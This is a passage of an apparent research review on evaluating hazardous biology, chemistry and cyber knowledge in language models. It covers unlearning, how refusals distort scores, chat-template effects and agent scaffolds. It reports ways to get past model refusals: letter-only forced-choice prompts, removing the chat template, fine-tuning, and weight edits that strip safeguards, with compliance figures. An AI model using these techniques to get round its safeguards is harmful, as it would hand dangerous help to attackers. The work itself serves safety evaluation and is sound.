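The original model scored 70% on the written answers. NPO and RMU look equally successful on multiple choice alone, where both score close to chance. The written answers suggest that RMU left more of the hazardous knowledge accessible, but they also show that NPO damaged the model more generally. In one example, both models chose the same wrong option, but when asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced an ungrammatical sentence. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had lowered the scores of all four answer letters together, so its wrong choice did not come from a changed judgment about which option was correct.

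In the same example, the original model's written answer begins with the letter of the correct option, which suggests that the options were still in the prompt. The 70% may therefore reflect some guessing as well as recall. An open-ended test also needs a control on harmless subjects, because a model that can no longer write coherent text will score close to zero whatever it knows.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases. Both methods brought their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, to around chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. On written answers to common health questions, removing words and phrases made the model at least ten times less correct,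 while removing documents had a milder effect. Neither method did much harm to performance on general instructions. Because the multiple-choice scores were already around chance, they could not show most of the difference between the two methods. However, Rathi and Radford gave the models different final training for the two kinds of test, so the format was not the only thing that changed.

Developers have started to use more open-ended tests of biology. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, that asks for short answers and has GPT-4o grade them. Another test has 70 open questions on expertise that few people have, graded against a rubric. Some other tests in the paper keep the options but allow more than one to be correct. With four options and at least one correct, there are 15 possible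 answers, so a random guess succeeds less than 7% of the time, though the wording of the options can still contain clues.

### What a knowledge test leaves out

Even a test with no guessable questions would cover only part of what an attacker needs. A model might know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dangerous capability may also require working with images or using software tools. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that most earlier biology benchmarks tested a model's knowledge with single queries.

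Other kinds of test are meant to cover the rest. *BioTIER* (2026) describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory methods, and "uplift" studies, which measure whether people do better at a task with an AI's help. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models tools and recommends tasks that match the steps of a path to harm, so that the results together suggest whether a model could complete the whole path.

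Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how differently models can rank on knowledge and practice. Meta gave four open models WMDP's cybersecurity questions and three sets of practical exercises. The first set, Cybench, contains 40 hacking challenges, and each model had ten attempts per challenge. In the second, the Hack The Box exercises, Meta described the target and its weaknesses, and supplied the result of any step the model failed. The table leaves out the third set, 12 private challenges in exploiting flaws in compiled programs, because every model solved only one or two.

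| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | Cybench challenges solved | Hack The Box steps completed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 53.7% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 41.9% |

Llama 4 Maverick had the highest knowledge score and solved the fewest Cybench challenges, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest knowledge score and solved the most. On Hack The Box, where the models had more help, the two with the higher knowledge scores also completed more steps. Knowledge may matter more when a model is given the plan, but four models and a few dozen exercises are too few to establish that. None of the models fully broke into any of the ten Hack The Box machines, and nobody could have predicted this from their knowledge scores, which ranged from 61% to 71%.

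The main argument for multiple-choice tests is practical. They take few resources to run, different teams can use the same questions, and they work on base models, which often can't write a usable answer or operate a tool. O'Brien and colleagues chose the format partly because their models had no chat training and they needed to test each one many times during long fine-tuning attacks. Their main comparison is also well supported, because the filtered model did worse on the guessable, robust and cloze questions. The format provides much weaker support for a claim about a single model, such as the claim that it knows too little virology to be dangerous.

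## How do refusals distort a capability score?

Asking for written answers prevents a model from guessing from the options, but it also makes a safety-trained model more likely to refuse. Most scoring rules count a refusal as a wrong answer, so the score reflects both the model's ability and its willingness to answer. The resulting error can't exceed the refusal rate, which is below 2% on some tests of hazardous knowledge and close to 100% on others.

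When a dangerous capability evaluation counts refusals as errors, a model can get a low score, which is the reassuring result, by refusing. Tests of hacking agents often use this rule. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI security agents, the software ends an attempt at the first refusal it detects, and refused attempts at Cybench's hacking challenges count as failures. The rule makes sense in an ordinary exam, where it prevents a model from raising its accuracy by skipping hard questions. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, uses it for that reason.

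### The arithmetic

Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and has accuracy *a* on those it answers. If refusals count as wrong:

score = (1 − r) × a

If the model had answered everything, it would also have got some share *x* of the refused questions right:

score without refusals = (1 − r) × a + r × x

The test does not measure *x*, but *x* must be between 0 and 1, so the score without refusals is between (1 − r)a and (1 − r)a + r.

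If a model refuses 40% of questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly, counting refusals as wrong gives a score of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Without refusals, it could score anywhere from 36% to 76%. If the developer had set an alert threshold at 50%, the model would score well below it, although its real ability might be well above.

The range is always as wide as the refusal rate. On a four-option exam, its bottom end is unlikely, because random guesses on the refused questions would bring the score to about 46%. The range accounts only for refusals, so better elicitation could push the score above 76% by also raising accuracy on the answered questions.

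### Scoring only the answered questions

An evaluator could instead leave out the refused questions and report 60%. This assumes the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the 40 the model refuses are all about dangerous pathogens. If it could answer 90% of those correctly, it would score 72% on the full test if it refused nothing. If it could answer only 10%, it would score 40%. The evaluator would report 60% in both cases.

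Refusals in *ABC-Bench* cluster by task. One task involves evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of it, even though the prompt concealed the malicious purpose. On a task about programming a laboratory robot, only GPT-5.4 refused any samples. For the three models that refused the screening task, an average over the answered samples would contain no information about that task.

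The refused questions are not always the most dangerous ones. According to *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), refusals depend on the surface wording of a request, so a model may refuse a routine request that contains a flagged keyword but miss a hazard hidden in a protein file. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) found that some models refused questions about illegal but biologically non-toxic substances, such as psilocybin, more often than questions about hazardous biology.

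SecureBio, which develops biology tests for AI models, had this problem with its test of molecular biology methods. An unreleased model answered every question and scored 56.2%. Claude Opus 4 did better on the questions it answered but refused more than half of the test, so SecureBio ranked the unreleased model first among models that answered more than half. A model that refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the rest right could score anywhere from 30% to 80% without refusals, so we can't tell from these results which of the two models would have scored higher if both had answered everything.

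Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence of how well models would do on questions they refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, they gave WMDP's questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both as multiple choice and as open questions without the options. The models' multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they refused in open form as on questions they never refused. In this case *x* was close to *a*, and counting refusals as wrong would have understated the models' knowledge. But both models are small, and some of their correct choices were probably guesses.

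### Which questions draw refusals

Most WMDP questions look like ordinary exam questions, and models rarely refuse them in multiple-choice form. In its report on Code World Model, Meta found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions. The three other models refused no questions in either subject. Refusals could therefore have lowered gpt-oss-120b's biology score of 86.3% by at most 0.6 points, which is less than the margin of error. gpt-oss-120b refused between 3% and 4% of Meta's private questions about the laboratory work behind biological agents.

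Open-ended questions draw more refusals, especially if they ask for help with an attack. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, wrote a set of such requests and tested several models on them, including Llama-3.1-8B. Together with the results from Epifantsev and colleagues, this gives refusal rates for one model on three kinds of question:

| Questions given to Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal rate |
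|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice | close to 0% |
| WMDP, without the options | about 10% |
| Open requests for help with biological weapons | over 99% |

An evaluator could conclude from the last row that the model has no dangerous knowledge of biology, although it scores 73% on WMDP's biology questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss likewise scored zero on one free-response test because it refused to answer.

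Refusal rates also vary between models and with the chat template. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that 52 models differed by more than 90 percentage points in how they handled biology prompts that a model should decline. *BioRefusalAudit* tested Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on 75 biology prompts. The model refused 65 of them with its chat template and none without it. Formatting alone could therefore change this model's capability score substantially, although an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless.

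### Forced choice

Epifantsev and colleagues looked for the part of a multiple-choice prompt that prevents refusals. They took 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. Almost all of the model's refusals begin with the word "I", so they used the probability of that word as a sign of refusal. When the prompt contained only the question and its options, this probability was still about 50%. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter reduced it to about 5% and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 75%. Qwen3-8B behaved in the same way. Two evaluators who show a model the same questions and options could record very different refusal rates because of one line in the prompt.

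They also tracked how the models' predictions changed from layer to layer. With multiple-choice questions, the correct letter became likely within a few middle layers, while refusal stayed unlikely throughout. With open-ended questions, a refusal gradually became more likely over many layers. When they switched off ten components of Llama that promote answer letters, the probability of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. This suggests that choosing a letter partly suppresses refusal, but the effect was small and did not appear in Qwen.

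Forced choice also affects larger models and openly harmful requests. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 300 requests about subjects such as fraud, violence and surveillance. When they rewrote the open requests as a choice among harmful options, the share of replies with concrete harmful details rose on average from about 5% to just over 50%. GPT-5, however, gave harmful help less than 5% of the time on these questions. The prompts also differed in how much explanation they requested, so the choice format may not account for the whole increase.

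Adding an option to refuse restored most refusals in the strongest models. It reduced harmful replies from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o and from 96.7% to 6.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding an "I decline to answer" option to a knowledge test could therefore lower a model's score even though its knowledge is unchanged.

These results make forced choice attractive for measuring knowledge but unsuitable for measuring safeguards. A model's correct answer to a WMDP question is weak evidence of whether it would refuse the same question from a user. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting results from open-ended questions alongside any multiple-choice score that a developer cites as evidence of safety.

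### Counting refusals

An evaluator needs an accurate refusal rate to use the bounds. Many evaluators search replies for phrases such as "I can't", which can miss less obvious refusals. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes responded to Cybench challenges with general advice instead of trying to solve them. Meta calls these replies possible "soft refusals" and suggests that they may help explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges. The detection method can also change a study's conclusions. Gringras calculated that classifying refusals by keyword instead of with a model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

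Some refusals may not come from the model at all. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, sent 200 open-ended questions on chemistry and biology to 12 commercial models. Besides written refusals, they received many empty replies, which they attribute to filters that the provider runs outside the model. A second model rated how usable the harmful content in each answer was, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then calculated expected harm with the same kind of product as the refusal formula:

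expected harm = (1 − r) × average severity of the answers

The table shows this figure twice, once with empty replies counted as harmless and once assuming the blocked answers would have been as severe as the others.

| Model | Written refusals | Empty replies | Expected harm, empty replies harmless | Expected harm, empty replies like the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5% | 19.5% | 58.3 | 73.0 |
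| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0% | 17.0% | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 3.0% | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 looks less dangerous than GPT-3.5 Turbo in one column and more dangerous in the other. Counting blocked replies as harmless is reasonable when measuring what a user can get from the service today. But a provider can change or switch off a filter, so these replies are missing data when measuring the model's own capability. The scores are also rough. The judge rated answers 18.4 points higher than three human experts did on average, and Jin and colleagues use its ratings only to compare models.

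Filters could distort knowledge tests too. Jin and colleagues also gave the models 3,773 multiple-choice questions and counted empty replies as wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% in biology, compared with 84.7% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. A filter that blocked some questions could explain the lower score, but so could a real difference in knowledge.

### Recovering an answer with letter-likelihood scoring

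Letter-likelihood scoring avoids the problem by ignoring refusals. The software records the most probable of the four letters, even if the model is about to begin its reply with "I can't". The refusal rate is therefore always zero, and the score no longer depends directly on whether the model would refuse.

The recovered letter doesn't show whether the model would help a user who asked the question, or whether it could write a correct and usable answer. The large swings in Gemma-2's letter-likelihood scores suggest that the letter may also be a less reliable sign of knowledge when the model was about to write something else. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the probability of the correct letter developed in the same way whether or not the model refused the open version of the question. This is reassuring on the last point, although they prompted the model to reply with a letter.

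### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The Safety Gap Toolkit, which the research organisation FAR.AI released in July 2025, measures knowledge and willingness separately and then multiplies them. Dombrowski and colleagues define a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests, and estimate it as:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × compliance rate

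The safety gap is the difference in this figure between a model without its safeguards and the original. The toolkit uses letter-likelihood scoring for WMDP, so refusals by the original model can't lower its accuracy. The compliance rate is measured on 1,111 open requests, generated by another language model, for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A judge model classifies each reply as compliant or not.

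Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards in two ways, by fine-tuning on harmful examples and by editing the weights directly to suppress refusals. The table shows the biology results for fine-tuning, with the products calculated from their figures.

| Llama-3 model | WMDP accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Product, before → after |
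|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 |
| 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 |
| 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 |
| 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 |

According to Dombrowski and colleagues' summary, accuracy rises with model size from around 55% to 85%, and removing the safeguards raises compliance from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. Some results fall outside those ranges. Two 70B models complied with 18% and 39% of the biology requests before any change, and editing the weights raised compliance to 98% or more in the 8B and 70B models. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, so almost all of the increase in the product of accuracy and compliance comes from compliance.

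The paper concludes that the safety gap widens as models get larger. The gap grows from 0.32 for the 1B model to 0.65 for the 405B model, but it is smaller for the 70B model (0.49) than for the 8B model (0.53) because the original 70B model refused less. A small gap can therefore mean weak safeguards instead of little dangerous knowledge. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, complied with 74% of the biology requests before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning lowered its product from 0.38 to 0.23. For someone deciding whether to release a model's weights, the product after safeguards are removed is more informative than the gap.

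Fine-tuning also made the models' answers worse. When another model rated their answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, the quality ratings typically fell by 10 to 30 points. Larger models declined less, with ratings falling from 93% to 70% for the 8B model but only from 97% to 92% for the 405B model. Editing the weights directly had almost no effect on quality. WMDP accuracy did not reflect the decline, because a model can still pick the correct letter when its writing has become worse. The product may therefore overstate how useful a fine-tuned model would be to an attacker.

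Another problem with multiplying the compliance rate by the accuracy, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, is that the two come from different questions. The compliance rate comes from openly harmful requests and the accuracy from mostly benign exam questions, whereas in the refusal formula (1 − r) and *a* come from the same questions. If a model is less accurate on the harmful requests than on the exam, the product is too high. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test and warn that publishing one could itself be a security risk.

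Guessing also inflates the product of accuracy and compliance. A model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score about 0.25 by answering WMDP at random, and 0.46 on the biology questions by always choosing the longest option. This matters most when comparing models of different sizes, where differences in accuracy affect the result. When comparing the same model before and after its safeguards are removed, accuracy hardly changes, so the safety gap mainly measures the change in compliance.

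## Can a base model and its safety-trained version be compared fairly?

A base model and its safety-trained version can be compared only approximately, because no prompt suits both equally well. A base model often needs several solved examples before it answers in the right form, whereas a chat model has learned to reply inside its template. Giving both models the same format puts one of them at a disadvantage, but if each gets its own format, a difference in their scores could come from either the prompt or the model. The format barely matters on some tests, but on others it changes a model's score by more than 30 points.

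A developer needs to compare a base model fairly with its safety-trained version when checking whether safety training has reduced the model's knowledge of, say, pathogens. Most of the evidence about such comparisons comes from tests of mathematics, general knowledge and refusals, so applying it to hazardous knowledge is an inference.

### What switching on the template changes

Turning on the chat template in EleutherAI's harness adds markers, removes the space before the answer and, by default, splits the solved examples into separate turns. Many models use different tokens for a letter with and without a leading space, so letter-likelihood scoring uses different probabilities when the template is on. The markers between the user and assistant turns also separate "Answer:" from the letter.

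With the chat template, an examiner can either spread the examples over several turns or put them all in one user message with the real question. The single message resembles a worksheet that a user has pasted in, and the model has to infer that it should reply with only a letter. An examiner could accurately describe either prompt as "five examples, with chat template".

The examiner can also begin the model's reply with words such as "The answer is:". If the chat template is used, these words go after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which makes an answer letter a likely next token again. Without the template, they go at the end of the prompt.

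A base model may never have seen the chat template's markers in training. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. Some other base models perform better with these prompts, but a low score on them is very weak evidence about a base model's knowledge.

Models that have a chat template don't always perform best with it. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), six models answered 200 maths questions with one solved example in the prompt. Applying each model's own template lowered accuracy for all six, usually substantially.

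### The same model on a leaderboard, with and without its template

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that used the harness, listed one 8-billion-parameter model twice, with average scores of 27.0 and 21.5. A user called Yuma42 pointed this out in a discussion thread titled *Question*. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the model scored about 75 in one run and 41 in the other. The leaderboard's staff explained that only the higher-scoring run had used the chat template. The two runs also used different numerical precision, but the staff did not think that caused the difference.

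The leaderboard averaged six tests, so a 34-point difference on IFEval would change the average by about 5.7 points. The average actually differed by 5.5 points, and a user in the thread noted that the other scores matched. The template therefore greatly affected instruction following but barely affected the other five tests. Those included multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, which resemble a test like WMDP more than IFEval does.

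The template can also lower a score. In *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, Etherll complained that a version of Qwen2.5-7B did much worse after the leaderboard re-ran it with its template, but gave no figures. The staff replied that using the template matched the model's intended use, and that the leaderboard showed only the most recent run, whichever format it had used. In pankajmathur's *Updated "use_chat_template" to false*, the staff accepted a developer's request to test a model without its template. The leaderboard could therefore have tested neighbouring models in the ranking in different formats.

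### Does instruction tuning weaken few-shot performance?

If training a model as an assistant makes it worse at learning from examples in the prompt, then a few-shot test favours the base model. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, studied this by blending the weights of 18 open base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions:

blended weights = base weights + λ × (tuned weights − base weights)

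The method, called partial adaptation, blends the base model with the tuned model and requires no further training. The blend is set by λ, which runs from 0 for the base model to 1 for the tuned model. The study tested nine values of λ, in steps of one eighth, on 21 datasets with solved examples in the prompt. The datasets covered general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, logic and finance.

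The table shows five of the 18 models. The last column gives the change in AlpacaEval win rate when the best blend replaces the fully tuned model. AlpacaEval tests how well a model answers open-ended user requests.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Best blend | λ of best blend | AlpacaEval change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 points |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
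| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 4/8 | −10.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |

Every model had its best few-shot score when its tuning was scaled back (λ below 1). In 17 of the 18 cases, a blend of the base and tuned models beat both, by up to 2.5 points. But scaling back the tuning usually made the model somewhat worse at following instructions.

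Whether full instruction tuning weakens few-shot performance in general is less clear. The tuned version scored lower than the base model in nine of the 18 pairs and higher in the other nine. All the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models got worse with tuning, and all the models from Llama 3.1 to 3.3 got better. Developers may have improved their training methods between those releases.

The gains from blending may also be slightly overstated, because İrsoy and colleagues chose the best of nine values using the same datasets they used to report the score. All their prompts were plain text with no chat markers, so some of what blending restored could be the model's ease with plain text rather than its ability to learn from examples. Running the tuned models with their chat templates would have helped to separate the two.

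*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current instruction tuning causes a similar loss in a narrower skill, adapting to preferences or perspectives given in the prompt. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained models towards one of two opposing perspectives and measured how often a prompt could still steer them to either. With multiple-choice questions, that share fell from 88% to 0.9%. With free-text answers, steerability was scored on a different scale and fell only from 6.28 to 5.85. The training was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary instruction tuning probably does less damage, but the result shows how much the apparent loss can depend on the question format.

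Solved examples can also help the tuned model more than the base model. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested 16 models with up to a trillion parameters, allowing 20 attempts per question and counting a question as solved if any attempt was right. These are the results for Llama-3 70B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems:

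| | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Instruction-tuned model | about 58% | 91.5% |

An evaluator who used only the first column would conclude that tuning had badly damaged the model's arithmetic. With examples, most of the apparent damage disappears, so the tuned model must still have had the ability. But Munjal and colleagues also sampled the two models differently. The base model's attempts each started from a different likely first token, while the tuned model's attempts were repeated random samples. The base model's attempts may therefore have been more varied, which matters when only one has to be right.

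The marking software also affected the comparison. On a harder maths test, the base version of Qwen3-14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points when marked with one program and by 0.8 when marked with another. For Kimi-K2, a much larger model, the base version was ahead with one program and the tuned version with the other, though by only 0.4 points each time.

### The template also changes refusals

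Switching formats can change how often a model refuses questions, as well as how well it answers them. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, an early study of this effect, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on GSM8K, which contains nothing harmful, and then gave it 400 direct harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that received a 5.

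| Format used in fine-tuning | Tested in plain text | Tested with chat template | Tested with template and safety message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.8% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain text | 40.1% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Chat template | 34.1% | 11.0% | 1.1% |

Even before any fine-tuning, removing the template made the most harmful replies about four times as common. The maths training weakened refusals in every test format. Within each of the first two test formats, refusals weakened more when the training had used that same format. The effect was clearest with the safety message, a system message telling the model to be safe. When Lyu and colleagues used it in both training and testing, the harmful share was 18.1%, compared with 1.1% when they trained with the template alone and added the message only for the test. They therefore recommended fine-tuning without a safety message and adding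 one afterwards.

A mismatch between training and test formats can also make a model less safe. The model trained with the chat template gave far more harmful replies in plain text (34.1%) than in its training format (11.0%). Removing the template to compare a chat model with a base model on equal terms may therefore also remove many of the chat model's refusals. Gemma 4 E2B, for example, refused most biology prompts with its template and none without it.

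*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) extends this finding to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The researchers trained the students on harmless data and ran all tests with the chat template. Gemma-2-2B complied with 16.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench before distillation, 19.2% after distillation in plain text, and 51.4% after distillation with the chat template. Llama and Qwen students also ended up less safe when distilled with the chat template than when distilled in plain text.

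Budathoki and colleagues report a rate of 18.3% for Gemma when only the student used the chat template and 16.9% when only the teacher did. The large increase appeared only when both used it. This suggests that the combination matters more than the student's template alone, which they conclude is the main cause.

Training with a safety message can work if the training rewards safe replies. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model with such a message and tested it without one, the reverse of what Lyu and colleagues recommend. The model produced unsafe output less often and kept most of its accuracy in mathematics. The two results are compatible because Lyu and colleagues trained on maths problems and did not reward refusals.

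Latif and colleagues also found that a chat model can have more than one normal format. Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off without changing the weights. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 points.

### A base model is not a refusal-free control

Base models refuse some harmful requests even without safety training, so an examiner can't entirely avoid refusals by testing the base model. They do refuse less often than chat models. Recent pretraining data probably contain replies written by chatbots, which could explain some of these refusals. They can't explain all of them, because the first LLaMA model also refuses some requests and its web data predate ChatGPT.

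The label "base" has also become less precise. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that developers of several recent models, including Qwen and OLMo 1.7, mixed instruction data into pretraining. A model trained on such data may have picked up some of an assistant's habits, including refusal.

Latif and colleagues measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave unsafe answers at different stages of training. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, and the final instruction-tuned version to 3.9%. On another set of harmful requests, the rates were 35.4% and 9.8%. The remaining 61% of the base model's SORRY-Bench answers may include off-topic answers as well as refusals, since both are harmless. Another version, trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning on general tasks,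 gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests. The base model had therefore refused or failed to answer some requests that a more compliant version would have answered.

Multiple choice may not remove the difference either. Epifantsev and colleagues cite work by Góral and colleagues in which models were asked to choose among options that were all wrong. Base models were more likely to decline than safety-trained ones. Evaluators should count refusals and off-topic answers for both checkpoints rather than assume the base model has none.

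### Running the chat model in both formats

One inexpensive precaution is to test the chat model with and without its template. *As a Language Model* (2026) uses this design to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format. It splits the usual comparison into two parts:

chat model with template − base model in plain text = (chat model with template − chat model in plain text) + (chat model in plain text − base model in plain text)

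Suppose the base model scores 60% in plain text, and the chat model scores 62% with its template and 55% without it. Comparing each model in its usual format shows a gain of 2 points. In plain text, however, the chat model is 5 points behind, and its template adds 7 points. The 5-point gap could reflect lost knowledge or unfamiliarity with plain text, so separating the two effects narrows down the explanation but doesn't settle it.

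*LLM DNA* (2025) argues for removing the template whenever researchers compare base and chat models. It found that this made a method for identifying related models 1 to 3% more accurate. That is a good reason to remove the template when tracing a model's ancestry, but it doesn't show that prompts without a template can elicit everything a chat model has learned.

### Giving each checkpoint its best format

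The examiner could instead look for the format in which each model does best. For base models, *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) recommends solved examples with very little instruction, because long instructions can confuse a model that has not learned to follow them. Its software also stops the output when the model starts to write another problem. For multiple-choice questions, *BOSE* uses a form of cloze scoring that compares complete statements, such as "The capital of China is Beijing" and "The capital of China is Shanghai".

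They tested this on 96 checkpoints from training runs of small models, assuming that scores should rise as pretraining continues. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the average rank correlation between score and amount of training rose from 0.42 to 0.55, where 1 would mean that scores never fell. On one maths test, however, the correlation dropped from 0.26 to 0.09.

This approach helps each model's score reflect its capability, but it introduces new differences. If the base model gets cloze scoring and the chat model chooses a letter, only the chat model's prompt lists the options, which can contain clues to the answer. An examiner who tries 20 formats on one model and two on the other will also tend to find a higher maximum score for the first, even if the models are equally capable. The examiner should try the same number of formats on each model and choose between them using questions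 that are not in the final test.

### Fine-tuning every model on the same task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before the test. They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023, and fitted this equation to their scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

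Here C is the amount of pretraining computation, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the chance score. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining computation. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the extra training, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on similar tasks.

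Two other checks support this explanation. Fine-tuning only some of the older models produced a gap much like the original one, and fine-tuning all of them removed it. On two other tests, newer models had no clear advantage under cloze scoring but gained one when the same questions listed the options, which memorising the test questions would not easily explain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that their findings hold for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, although they did not design the study to compare each base model with its own chat version.

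Fine-tuning both models on the same practice questions gives them equal experience with that type of question. *Deep Ignorance* used the same idea in its familiarity check for models with and without biology data. But the fine-tuning may also teach the subject itself. For example, 600,000 maths problems could easily teach a weak model some mathematics. The practice questions for a test of hazardous knowledge therefore need to cover harmless subjects.

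Fine-tuning weakens refusals, as Lyu and colleagues found when they trained models on maths problems. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports much less harm when a model trains on its own answers to harmless questions than when it trains on answers written by people. Fewer refusals help when measuring knowledge, but the score then comes from a modified model and can't show how the released version would respond to users.

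### Tuning a short learned prompt

A lighter option trains only part of the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan replaces written instructions with ten trainable vectors, which don't correspond to any words, in front of each question. The vectors are trained for about 80 steps on the benchmark's practice questions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about a minute and a half and adjusts only about 40,000 numbers.

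Erkan tracks format and knowledge separately. During training, the share of answers in the required format rose to 90–100%, while the share of correct answers, regardless of format, stayed flat. Learned prompts also left a smaller gap between base and chat models than plain questions or three solved examples. Most of the original gap on these tests therefore seems to have come from formatting.

Tuning ten vectors is less likely to add knowledge than full fine-tuning, because the vectors can store far less new information. The method still needs practice questions in the same format as the test, and these may not exist for a dangerous capability evaluation. The vectors might also change refusals, since an instruction to reply with only a letter already suppresses them in some models. Erkan's two measures would not distinguish that effect from better formatting, so anyone using the method on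 hazardous questions would also need to record refusals before and after tuning.

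## How much do tools and agent scaffolds change the result?

Changing only the scaffold around a model can move its score by almost 30 percentage points, and raising the limit on how long the model may work can matter as much. On some tests, though, both effects are close to zero. Most of the evidence comes from general-assistant, coding and maths tasks, but UK AISI has also measured how higher limits affect cybersecurity scores.

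Tests of hacking or AI research skills usually run the model as an agent. Software prompts the model for its next step, carries it out, shows the model the result and repeats. The test's format therefore includes the tools, the instructions, the handling of long histories, and the limits on time, text and attempts.

### How each part can hold a score down

A model uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed form. If the software can't read the request, the model loses a step or even the whole attempt. Older models are especially likely to have this problem. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, updated its measurements in January 2026, it left out GPT-3.5 and its predecessors, partly because they would have needed significant changes to the tool-calling scaffold (METR, 2026).

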